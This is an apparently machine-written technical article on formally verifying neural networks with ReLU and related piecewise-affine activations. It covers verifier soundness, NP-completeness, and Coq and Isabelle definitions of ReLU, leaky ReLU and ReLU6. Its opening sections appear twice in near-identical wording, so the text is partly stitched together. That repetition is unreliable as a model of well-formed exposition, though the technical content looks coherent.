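# Formal Verification of ReLU and Other Piecewise-Affine Activation Functions

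## Neural networks, machine-checked proofs and the place of the activation function

An artificial neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by alternating two kinds of operation. An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants called biases. An activation function then transforms each of the resulting numbers, which makes the network non-linear. The best-known activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The network's designer chooses the activation function, and training sets the weights and biases.

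Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove that its outputs meet a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Testing cannot prove this when the set is infinite, as it usually is, because tests cover only finitely many inputs. ReLU is a simple function, max(0, x), with no trained parameters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who introduced a solver for ReLU networks in *Reluplex*, attribute the difficulty of proving properties of networks to the activation functions.

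### A small network and a claim about it

In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which together map an input x to f(Ax + b). The entries of Ax + b, the inputs to f, are called pre-activations. A feedforward network is a chain of layers in which each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The last layer often uses the identity for f and so returns its pre-activations unchanged.

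A network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output is large enough to show the main difficulties:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁), h₂ = ReLU(z₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the inputs range over the square [−1, 1]², and consider the claim that y ≤ 2.5 everywhere on it. At the point (1, 0.5), the pre-activations are 1.5 and 0.5. ReLU leaves both unchanged, so y = 2. At (−0.5, 1), they are 0.5 and −1.5. ReLU replaces the second with 0, so y = 0.5. Both values satisfy the claim, but they don't prove it for the rest of the square, where a single point with y above 2.5 would refute it.

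The claim is an output-range property, which says that every input in one set gives an output in another. Robustness properties are similar. A classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. It is robust around an image if no small change to the image changes the pick. When "small" means that each pixel value changes by at most ε, the permitted images form a box. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, express the robustness question as a search for an input in the box whose output lies in the region where the decision is wrong. The property holds exactly when no such input exists. For the small network, the corresponding search is for a point of the square with y > 2.5.

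Real instances differ from this one mostly in size. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each has five inputs describing the positions and motion of two aircraft, 300 ReLUs, and five outputs that rank turn advisories. Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The original runs took anything from seconds to days per question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues on the annual contest between verification tools, still lists ACAS Xu among the benchmarks, now with a limit of 116 seconds per question. It also lists a much larger network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

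### What a verifier returns and what a proof assistant checks

The tools in that contest are automatic verifiers, which run without human guidance. Each takes a network file, a property and a time limit, and reports that the property holds, that it fails (with an input that breaks it), or that the result is unknown. α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in 2026, computes bounds on every neuron's value. If the bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds, it splits the problem into smaller ones and computes bounds for those.

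A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds for the stated model. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that a complete verifier needs a search that is exponential in the worst case, while an incomplete one runs in polynomial time on an approximation and sometimes reaches no definite answer.

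Of the two definite answers, "fails" is easier to trust, because anyone can check it by running the network on the offending input. A "holds" answer may rest on a long computation inside a large program, where a bug can produce a false "holds" that looks like a true one.

Proof assistants, such as Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025), Isabelle and Lean, address that weakness. They are programs in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small core, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. Proof assistants also run procedures that find proofs of routine facts; Coq, for instance, has one for linear inequalities over the real numbers. A mistake in such a procedure wastes time but does not produce a false theorem, because the kernel still checks the resulting proof.

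The kernel cannot check whether a definition matches what its writer intended. If a file defines a function named ReLU but gives it the wrong value at 0, the kernel will still accept correct proofs about that function. The definition is therefore part of the trusted base, which is everything the result depends on that has not been proved correct. The trusted base also includes the kernel and the procedure that copied the network's weights into the file.

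"Certified" can describe several of these situations. It can mean that a sound method returned "holds". In a stricter use, the verifier also produces a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a small separate program, the checker, can validate without repeating the search. In a still stricter use, someone has used a proof assistant to prove either that the checker accepts only true claims or that the network itself has the property. To interpret a claim that a network is certified, a reader needs to know which program checked the claim and which mathematical function it is about.

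Verifiers and proof assistants can also divide a proof between them. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) consider a car that a network steers along a straight road in a crosswind. They prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and the position sensor errs by at most 0.25. The proof, by induction over time, needs only one fact about the network: if its two sensor readings a and b both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, its output plus 2a − b lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. A verifier checks that fact, and Daggitt and colleagues carried out the induction in each of four proof assistants.

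The theorem covers every controller that meets the condition, so the induction doesn't depend on the network's internals and involves no ReLU. However, applying the theorem to a particular network adds the verifier's answer that the network meets the condition to the trusted base.

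## Neural networks, machine-checked proofs and the place of the activation function

An artificial neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by alternating two kinds of operation. An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants called biases. An activation function then transforms each resulting number, which makes the network non-linear. The best-known activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's designer chooses the activation function, and training sets the weights and biases.

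Formal verification of a neural network tries to prove that the network's outputs meet a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Tests cannot prove this because they cover finitely many inputs, and the set is usually infinite. ReLU can be written in one line and has no trained parameters, yet Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who introduced a solver for ReLU networks in *Reluplex*, attribute the difficulty of proving properties of networks to the activation functions.

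### A small network and a claim about it

Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which together map an input x to f(Ax + b). The entries of Ax + b, called pre-activations, are the inputs to the activation function. A feedforward network is a chain of such layers without loops, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The last layer often uses the identity for f, so it returns its pre-activations unchanged.

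A network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output is large enough to show the main difficulties:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁), h₂ = ReLU(z₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the claim is that y ≤ 2.5 for every input in the square [−1, 1]². At the point (1, 0.5), the pre-activations are 1.5 and 0.5. ReLU leaves both unchanged, so y = 2. At (−0.5, 1), they are 0.5 and −1.5. ReLU replaces the second with 0, so y = 0.5. Both points satisfy the claim, but they don't prove it for the rest of the square, where a single point with y above 2.5 would refute it.

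The claim is an output-range property, which says that every input in a given set produces an output in another given set. Robustness properties have a similar form. A classifier typically has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. It is robust around an image if no small change to the image changes the class it picks. If "small" means that each pixel moves by at most ε, the permitted images form a box. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) write the robustness question as a search for an input in the box whose output lies in the region where the decision is wrong. The property holds exactly when no such input exists. For the small network, the corresponding search is for a point in the square where y > 2.5.

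Real instances differ from this one mostly in size. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with five inputs, 300 ReLUs and five outputs that determine a turn advisory. Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual contest between verification tools, which still uses ACAS Xu as a benchmark. Each question now has a time limit of 116 seconds, whereas Katz and colleagues' original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The contest's networks range in size up to an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

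### What a verifier returns and what a proof assistant checks

The tools in that contest are automatic verifiers, which search for an answer without human guidance. Each receives a network file, a property and a time limit, and returns one of three answers: the property holds, the property fails (with an input that violates it), or unknown. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on the neurons' values. If the bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds, it splits the problem into smaller ones and computes bounds for those.

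A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the stated model. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete verifier needs a search that is exponential in the worst case, while an incomplete one uses a polynomial-time approximation and sometimes reaches no definite answer.

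Of the two definite answers, "fails" is easier to trust because anyone can check it by running the network on the offending input. A "holds" answer may rest on a long computation inside a large program, where a bug can produce a false "holds" that looks like a true one.

Proof assistants address that weakness. A proof assistant, such as Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025), Isabelle or Lean, is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small core, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. Proof assistants also run procedures that find proofs of routine facts; Coq has one for linear inequalities over the real numbers. A mistake in such a procedure wastes time but does not produce a false theorem, because the kernel still checks the resulting proof.

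The kernel cannot check whether a definition matches what its writer intended. If a file defines a function called ReLU with the wrong value at 0, the kernel will still accept correct proofs about that function. The trusted base, meaning everything that must be assumed correct for the result to hold, therefore includes the definition, the kernel and any unverified program that copied the network's weights into the file.

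The word "certified" covers several of these situations. It can mean that a sound method returned "holds". In a stricter sense, the verifier also produces a certificate, a record that a small separate program, the checker, can use to validate the answer without repeating the search. In a still stricter sense, someone has used a proof assistant to prove that the checker accepts only true claims, or to prove the network's property directly. Readers of a claim that a network is certified need to know which program checked the claim and which mathematical function it is about.

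A single proof can also use both a verifier and a proof assistant. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) proves that a car steered by a network along a straight road in a crosswind never leaves the road, however long it drives. The proof assumes that the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and that the position sensor errs by at most 0.25. It needs only one fact about the network: if the current sensor reading a and the previous reading b both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then the network's output plus 2a − b lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. A verifier checks this fact, and the rest of the proof is an induction over time, which Daggitt and colleagues carried out in four proof assistants.

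Their induction works for every controller that meets the condition, so it doesn't depend on the network's internals and needs no definition of ReLU. But the verifier's answer becomes part of the trusted base. Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023), in *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, formalize the network itself in Coq, partly so that Coq can be used when automatic proving fails. This requires a formal definition of the activation function.

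### Why the activation function makes proof hard

Without activation functions, the difficulty disappears. Two consecutive affine maps combine into one, since W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), and repeating this step reduces a network of any depth to a single affine map. In the small network, replacing ReLU with the identity gives y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. The largest value on the square is then 2, which settles the claim in one line, but for a different function. At (−0.5, 1), the reduced network returns −1, while the original returns 0.5.

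For larger affine networks, finding a violating input means solving a linear programme, which is to find a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Linear programmes are solvable in polynomial time, so, as Bollig points out, verification without activation functions also takes polynomial time.

ReLU prevents the flattening, but the network is still affine on any part of the input set where every ReLU stays in one phase. A ReLU is active when its pre-activation is at least 0, and returns the pre-activation; it is inactive when its pre-activation is at most 0, and returns 0. At exactly 0 both phases apply and give the same value. If the first ReLU of the small network is active and the second inactive, then x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, and a linear programme can decide whether y exceeds 2.5 there.

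The small network has four such phase patterns, and a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. The number can be lower. For example, adding a third neuron with pre-activation x₁ + 3 to the small network would add no patterns, because its pre-activation stays between 2 and 4 on the whole square. Katz and colleagues found that general-purpose solvers ran into the exponential growth in practice when each ReLU was given as a choice between two cases. Their own solver postpones choosing a phase for as long as it can, and in their experiments it could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs.

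No method is likely to avoid the blow-up on every network. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input and output satisfying given linear constraints is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

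The argument turns 3-SAT into a network verification problem. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 0 when all three statements are false and 1 otherwise. With k clauses, the sum of these expressions therefore equals k exactly when the choice satisfies every clause. The inputs must also be 0 or 1, which linear constraints on a box cannot enforce but additional ReLUs can. In Bollig's version of the proof, ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5 is zero only at r = 0 and r = 1. A fast method for verifying all such networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

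The original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. To show that the problem belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues had used the violating input itself as evidence, without showing that one with reasonably few digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used the phase pattern, which reduces the problem to a linear programme. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, however many affine operations surround them. Simplifying the network in other ways helps little, since they showed that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. Bournez and colleagues have since shown that it is also NP-complete for deep networks only four neurons wide.

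These results concern the search for a violating input. Proving that none exists is coNP-complete, and most complexity theorists expect that problems of this kind do not always have short certificates. If they are right, some true properties of ReLU networks have no short certificate in any format, including proofs written for a proof assistant.

### Three senses of "bottleneck"

A network's activation semantics are the exact mathematical meaning of its activation functions in a model, including at boundary points such as 0, where two pieces meet. Calling them the bottleneck of machine-checked verification could mean that they create too many cases, that they require too much labour, or that it is hard to match the function in the proof to the one that runs.

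The complexity results make it hard to avoid, in the worst case, proofs that grow longer with the number of ReLUs whose phase the bounds leave open. They do not settle whether this happens on the networks that people train, but the sizes of real proofs and certificates would. If the number of cases is the problem, a better definition of ReLU will not solve it, because every correct definition has the same two phases.

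Before an activation function can be used in a proof in the Coq development, someone must prove that its pieces agree where they overlap. Aleksandrov and Völlinger expect pooling, which merges several neighbouring values into one, to take more effort than ReLU. If every later network can reuse a proof about ReLU, only the first team has to do that work, but if each new function means starting again, formal libraries will lag behind the networks in use.

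The function in a theorem about a network may differ from the one the deployed program computes. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for writing and verifying networks in Lean, lists file conversion and floating-point rounding among the possible sources of mismatch. How the network is modeled also affects how hard verification is. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that checking bit-level properties of quantized networks, which store numbers in a few bits, is PSPACE-hard, which most theorists believe is harder than NP-complete. To detect a mismatch that matters, one can look for an input on which the modeled and deployed functions differ enough to overturn a proved property. Neither the running time nor the kernel's approval will reveal the mismatch, because it need not slow a proof down or make it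 fail.

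## Defining ReLU and similar functions in a formal logic

*DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) gives three equivalent formulas for ReLU: the non-negative part of x, max{0, x}, and a function that returns x when x > 0 and 0 when x ≤ 0. In a proof assistant these are separate definitions, and someone has to prove them equal before a theorem about one applies to another. For ReLU these proofs take a few lines, but the choice of definition still matters because each one makes some later proofs easy and others awkward, and because two plausible formulas for a more complicated function can differ at a boundary point.

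### Four ways to write the function

Most formal work on ReLU uses one of four definitions. With x for the pre-activation and y for the output, they are:

- a maximum: y = max(0, x);
- a conditional: y = x if x > 0, and y = 0 otherwise;
- a relation: y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and either y = 0 or y = x;
- a list of pieces: y = 0·x + 0 on the region x ≤ 0, and y = 1·x + 0 on the region x ≥ 0.

The shortest definition of ReLU is as a maximum. Brucker and Stell (2026), in *Formalizing Neural Networks*, a library for Isabelle that first appeared in November 2025, define relu as max 0 v. TorchLean's *Activation functions (spec layer)* defines it in Lean as max(x, 0). Proof assistants have libraries of facts about max, which apply to ReLU when it is defined this way. One such fact is that max is monotone, so raising x never lowers max(0, x). A pre-activation between l and u therefore gives an output between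 max(0, l) and max(0, u), and the person writing the proof doesn't have to treat the two phases separately.

Debian's copy of *Rbasic_fun.v*, a source file from Coq's standard library, defines the maximum of two real numbers x and y with a test that returns y if x ≤ y and x otherwise. Unfolding max(0, x) therefore produces a conditional. Proofs can avoid unfolding the definition by using two lemmas from the same library, that max(x, y) = x whenever y ≤ x and that max(x, y) = y whenever x ≤ y. Both apply when x = y, so a proof that uses them doesn't depend on which branch handles a tie.

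Coq has a second library for constructive real numbers, each of which comes with a procedure for approximating it as closely as one likes. No general procedure can decide whether such a number is at most 0, because a number that matches 0 to a million digits may still be positive. An experimental Coq file avoids this test by defining the minimum of two constructive reals as (x + y − |y − x|)/2. Changing the minus sign before the absolute value to a plus gives the maximum, so ReLU, the maximum of x and 0, becomes (x + |x|)/2.

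The conditional suits proofs by cases. A proof assistant can split a claim about it into one goal for x > 0 and another for x ≤ 0, neither of which contains the conditional. However, the test must have a yes-or-no answer. TorchLean's ReLU works for any kind of number that has a zero and a maximum, while its leaky ReLU, which is a conditional, also needs a decidable ">". The difference matters because George and colleagues want to interpret one network definition over real numbers, floating-point numbers and intervals. The interval [−1, 2] has an obvious maximum with 0, which is [0, 2], but whether [−1, 2] is greater than 0 has no single answer. Proving continuity also takes more work with a conditional, because one has to show that the two branches agree where the test switches.

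The relation is a condition that a pair (x, y) either meets or fails, not a method for computing y. Before using it as a definition, we must therefore prove that every x has exactly one matching y. Proving the relation equivalent to the maximum is enough to show this.

Suppose y = max(0, x). The maximum of two numbers is at least as large as each of them, so y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, and it equals one of them, so y = 0 or y = x. Conversely, suppose these conditions hold. If y = 0, then y ≥ x gives x ≤ 0, so max(0, x) = 0 = y. If y = x, then y ≥ 0 gives x ≥ 0, so max(0, x) = x = y.

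Every part of the relation is a linear equation or inequality, the form that solvers and Coq's procedure for linear arithmetic accept. A proof need not use every part. In the small network from the previous section, y = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The inequalities alone give h₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ and h₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂, so y ≥ 2x₁ with no case split. Proving an upper bound requires the "either … or" part, which limits y to 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 2x₁. None of these exceeds 2 on the square [−1, 1]², so the claim that y ≤ 2.5 holds.

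Mistakes in a relation can be hard to notice. If the relation omits the "either … or" part, any y that is at least 0 and at least x qualifies. Theorems about this looser relation are still true of ReLU, because ReLU satisfies it, but upper bounds on y become unprovable. A worse mistake is to make both cases strict, as in "x < 0 and y = 0, or x > 0 and y = x". Then no y matches x = 0, so any statement about all matching outputs is automatically true at that input, and the kernel will accept a proof of it.

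Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, writes the relation with non-strict inequalities in both cases: x ≤ 0 and y = 0, or x ≥ 0 and y = x. The two cases share exactly one pair, x = 0 and y = 0. For solvers that accept linear inequalities and whole-number variables but no "or", Gokavarapu replaces the choice with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. Given bounds l ≤ x ≤ u with l < u, the conditions are

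y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ x − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the third condition becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and then y ≥ x gives x ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ x, so y = x, and then y ≥ 0 gives x ≥ 0. At x = 0 either value of δ works. Conversely, every correct pair (x, y) within the bounds satisfies all four conditions for some δ, so the encoding is exact, provided the bounds are correct. The first pre-activation of the small network ranges from −2 to 2. With u = 1 instead of 2, the inequality x ≤ u removes every input whose pre-activation lies between 1 and 2, so a solver that finds no violation has not checked those inputs.

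### The Coq record for piecewise-affine functions

A piecewise-affine function follows an affine formula Mx + b on each of finitely many regions. Aleksandrov and Völlinger represent such functions in Coq as a list of pieces, each consisting of a region and its formula, and build this representation in stages. The list is longer than the other definitions, but it is finite data that a program can break into its parts.

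The smallest unit is a linear constraint in n dimensions, which consists of a vector c with n entries and a number b. A point x satisfies the constraint when c·x ≤ b, where c·x is the dot product. A polyhedron is a list of such constraints, and a point belongs to it when it satisfies all of them. An empty list excludes no points, so it represents the whole space. A piece is a triple (P, M, b) of a polyhedron, a matrix and a vector, and it assigns the value Mx + b to each point x in P.

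The type of piecewise-affine functions, PWAF, is a record, which in Coq means a bundle of named fields. It has two fields. The first, called body, is a list of pieces. The second, called prop, is a proof that the list has a property called univalence:

for any two pieces (P₁, M₁, b₁) and (P₂, M₂, b₂) in the list, and any x that lies in both P₁ and P₂, M₁x + b₁ = M₂x + b₂.

Constructing a PWAF requires a proof of univalence, because that proof is one of its fields. Later theorems can then use univalence without checking it again.

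To evaluate a PWAF at x, Aleksandrov and Völlinger's function searches the list of pieces in order and returns the first one whose polyhedron contains x. If no polyhedron contains x, the search returns None, Coq's usual marker for a missing result, and a wrapper handles this case. Univalence guarantees that all matching pieces give the same value at x, so the order of the list doesn't affect the answer. Without it, a list could contain the pieces "0 on x ≤ 0" and "1 on x ≥ 0", and the answer at x = 0 would depend on which came first.

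The numbers in the record are Coq's standard real numbers. Aleksandrov and Völlinger chose them over rational or floating-point numbers because Coquelicot, a Coq library for real analysis, supports reasoning about derivatives of functions on the reals, and because Coq's procedure for linear arithmetic works on them. However, these reals have no digits to compute with, so running the search for a matching piece like an ordinary program does not produce a numeral. The search is a step inside a proof and relies on facts such as −0.5 ≤ 0.

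### ReLU as two pieces that overlap at 0

Aleksandrov and Völlinger first give ReLU as a conditional that returns 0 for x < 0 and x for x ≥ 0, so that 0 belongs only to the right-hand case. The record cannot express x < 0, because its constraints all use ≤. Their two polyhedra are therefore

P_left = {x : [1]·x ≤ 0} and P_right = {x : [−1]·x ≤ 0},

which are the half-lines x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. The left piece has the matrix [0] and the vector [0], and the right piece has [1] and [0]. The brackets matter to Coq, where a vector with one entry and a plain number have different types.

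Both polyhedra contain 0, so univalence must be proved. The definition ranges over all ordered pairs of pieces, and two pieces give four pairs. Pairing a piece with itself gives an equation with identical sides. The other two pairs contain the same pieces in opposite orders, so one argument covers both. Suppose x lies in both P_left and P_right. The first polyhedron gives x ≤ 0 and the second gives −x ≤ 0, so x = 0. Aleksandrov and Völlinger prove this step as a separate lemma. At x = 0, the left piece has the value [0]·[0] + [0] = [0], and the right piece has the value [1]·[0] + [0] = [0]. These values agree, which proves univalence and completes the record.

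The univalence proof catches some wrong definitions of ReLU but not others. If a typing error turned the right-hand formula into x + 0.1, the two pieces would give 0 and 0.1 at the point 0, and nobody could complete the record. If the error turned it into 2x, both pieces would give 0 at that point, and the same proof would still work. Ruling out the second kind of error requires proving that the record agrees with an independent definition, such as max(0, x). That proof is also short. On P_left the record gives 0, which is the maximum because x ≤ 0, and on P_right it gives x, which is the maximum because x ≥ 0.

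### Why closed pieces exclude the step function

Strict constraints would have made the univalence proof unnecessary, since the half-lines x < 0 and x ≥ 0 do not overlap. Aleksandrov and Völlinger chose non-strict constraints because linear programming usually works with them. Under strict constraints an optimum may not exist. For example, no largest number satisfies x < 1. They also limited the record to finitely many pieces because solvers accept only finitely many variables.

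A function defined under these two restrictions is continuous wherever it has a value. This is because a set defined by non-strict linear inequalities is closed, meaning it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points, and a function made of finitely many closed pieces that agree on their overlaps is continuous.

To see why, let f be such a function, let p be a point where it has a value, and let p₁, p₂, p₃, … be other such points that converge to p. Each of these points lies in at least one of finitely many pieces, so we can sort the sequence into finitely many subsequences, each inside a single piece, and discard the finite ones. Take an infinite subsequence inside a piece (P, M, b). Since P is closed, it also contains p. The values of f along the subsequence are Mpₖ + b, and they converge to Mp + b because affine maps are continuous. By univalence, Mp + b equals f(p),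 whichever piece the search picks for p. The values of f therefore converge to f(p) along every infinite subsequence, and so along the whole sequence.

The binary step function, which is 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for x > 0, shows why each assumption is necessary. With the closed pieces "0 on x ≤ 0" and "1 on x ≥ 0", univalence at 0 would require 0 = 1. If the second piece could be x > 0, the pieces would not overlap, so univalence would hold trivially and the record would contain a discontinuous function. Allowing infinitely many closed pieces would also admit the step function, because the pieces "0 on x ≤ 0" and "1 on x ≥ 1/n" for every whole number n ≥ 1 are all closed, agree wherever they overlap and together define it on the whole line.

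In the other direction, Aleksandrov and Völlinger rely on a known theorem that every continuous piecewise-affine function on the whole space can be split into affine pieces, each defined on a polyhedron. The function fits in the record if finitely many polyhedra suffice, as they do for ReLU, leaky ReLU and max pooling. A triangle wave is continuous but does not fit, because it rises and falls forever and so has infinitely many pieces.

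### Inputs that no piece covers

Univalence ensures that each input has at most one value, but an input may have none. For example, the pieces "0 on x ≤ 0" and "x on x ≥ 1" don't overlap, so univalence holds trivially and Coq accepts the record, but the search returns None at 0.5. An empty list of pieces is also a valid PWAF, with no values. A gap also makes it possible to approximate the step function, with "0 on x ≤ 0" and "1 on x ≥ 0.001". This approximation is continuous wherever it has a value, as the argument above implies, because the jump falls inside the gap.

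The record requires less than the textbook definition that Aleksandrov and Völlinger start from. In that definition, the polyhedra must together make up the function's whole domain, and their overlaps must have no interior, meaning that there are points outside the overlap arbitrarily close to every point in it. The record allows overlaps with an interior, but these cause no problems because two affine formulas that agree throughout such an overlap are the same formula.

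Aleksandrov and Völlinger do not require the pieces to cover every input. They define one predicate for "x lies in some piece" and another for "the function has the value y at x", and their correctness theorems have the first as a hypothesis. The theorems therefore do not apply to inputs that lie in no piece. Aleksandrov and Völlinger point out that their theorem about whole networks holds trivially when the constructed function has an empty domain, and that coverage of the network's inputs needs an additional proof. For ReLU, the proof of coverage takes one line, since every real number is at most 0 or at least 0.

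### Piecewise functions in Isabelle

Brucker and Stell define activation functions as ordinary Isabelle functions from real numbers to real numbers. They list 27 functions that act on one number at a time, some of which approximate others. Seven have piecewise-affine formulas, counting discontinuous functions. Two of these are identity, which has one piece, and sign, which is Isabelle's built-in sign function and returns −1, 0 or 1. The table shows the other five. Its last column gives the limit as v approaches the boundary point from the side whose formula does not apply at that point.

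| Function | Definition | Boundary point | Value there | Limit from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu | max(0, v) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| generalized_relu α m t, without a cap | αv if v ≤ t, otherwise v | t | αt | t |
| prelu α | αv if v < 0, otherwise v | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hard_sigmoid | 0 if v < −2.5; 1 if v > 2.5; otherwise 0.2v + 0.5 | −2.5 and 2.5 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| binary_step | 0 if v ≤ 0, otherwise 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

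The function generalized_relu has three parameters: a slope α, an optional cap m and a threshold t. When a cap is present, the function returns the smaller of the cap and the uncapped value. Brucker and Stell prove that relu is the special case with slope 0, no cap and threshold 0. The proof unfolds both definitions, and Isabelle's automation then proves the remaining goal, that "0·v if v ≤ 0, otherwise v" equals max(0, v).

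Other thresholds can make the function discontinuous, unlike ReLU. With α = 0, t = 1 and no cap, the function returns 0 at 1 and 1.001 at 1.001. In general, the uncapped function jumps from αt to t at the threshold, so it is continuous only when t = 0 or α = 1. The closed pieces "0 on v ≤ 1" and "v on v ≥ 1" disagree at 1, so a Coq record cannot be completed for them, although Isabelle accepts the function's definition without a warning.

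The definitions of prelu and generalized_relu assign the boundary point to different branches. At 0, prelu uses the formula v, because its test is v < 0, and generalized_relu with threshold 0 uses αv. Over the real numbers both formulas give 0, so the functions are equal for every α. TorchLean contains the same harmless discrepancy. Its *Supplemental Activation Operators* describes leaky ReLU with the condition x ≥ 0, while the formula in the accompanying theorem uses x > 0. The choice of branch does matter for binary_step, which Brucker and Stell remark is not continuous at 0. Changing its test from v ≤ 0 to v < 0 would change its value there from 0 to 1.

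A function on lists can have boundary points too. Brucker and Stell's argmax replaces each entry of a list with 1 if it equals the largest entry and with 0 otherwise. It turns [3, 2] into [1, 0] and [2, 3] into [0, 1], but it turns the tie [3, 3] into [1, 1]. Anyone proving a theorem about a classifier that uses this definition has to allow for an input that gets two classes.

Isabelle requires every function to have exactly one value at every input, and a definition by conditionals meets this requirement automatically. Brucker and Stell therefore do not have to prove univalence or coverage, and they can include the step function. However, the type of their functions does not guarantee continuity, which needs a separate proof for each function. An Isabelle function that takes another function as its argument can apply it to numbers but cannot list its pieces. Brucker and Stell partly make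 up for this with a data type of 27 names and a function that maps each name to its mathematical definition, so that a network can store "ReLU" as data. The polyhedra in the Coq record go further because other Coq functions can read and combine them, which makes it possible to compose the pieces of successive layers.

### Leaky ReLU, ReLU6 and max pooling

The piecewise definition of ReLU extends to similar functions with little extra work. Leaky ReLU returns x for positive inputs and αx for the rest, where α is a small slope, typically between 0.01 and 0.3 according to *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*. Its Coq record uses the same two polyhedra as ReLU's, with the matrix [α] replacing [0] on the left. The univalence proof again reduces the overlap to x = 0, where the two pieces agree for any α because α·0 + 0 = 0 = 1·0 + 0.

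Leaky ReLU can be defined as max(x, αx) only when α ≤ 1. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses this definition for α between 0 and 1. With α = 2, the function should return 1 at x = 1, but max(1, 2) is 2. Parametric ReLU has the same formula as leaky ReLU but learns α during training, so a proof that uses the maximum has to check that the trained α is at most 1. Defining the function as αx + (1 − α)·ReLU(x) avoids this check, because for any α it equals αx when x ≤ 0 and αx + (1 − α)x = x when x ≥ 0.

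ReLU6 caps ReLU's output at 6, so it has three pieces:

- 0 on x ≤ 0;
- x on 0 ≤ x ≤ 6;
- 6 on x ≥ 6.

The middle polyhedron has two constraints, −x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 6, and the right one has the constraint −x ≤ −6. Proving univalence now means checking three pairs of different pieces. The left and middle pieces share only the point 0, where both give 0. The middle and right pieces share only 6, where both give 6. The left and right pieces don't overlap, so there is nothing to prove for that pair. In Brucker and Stell's library, the same function is generalized_relu with slope 0, cap 6 and threshold 0.

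ReLU6(x) also equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 6). Both terms are 0 when x is below 0, only the first is nonzero between 0 and 6, and above 6 the difference is x − (x − 6) = 6. Similarly, hard_sigmoid(x) equals 0.2·(ReLU(x + 2.5) − ReLU(x − 2.5)). A tool that supports only affine maps and ReLU can therefore handle both functions, using two ReLUs for each.

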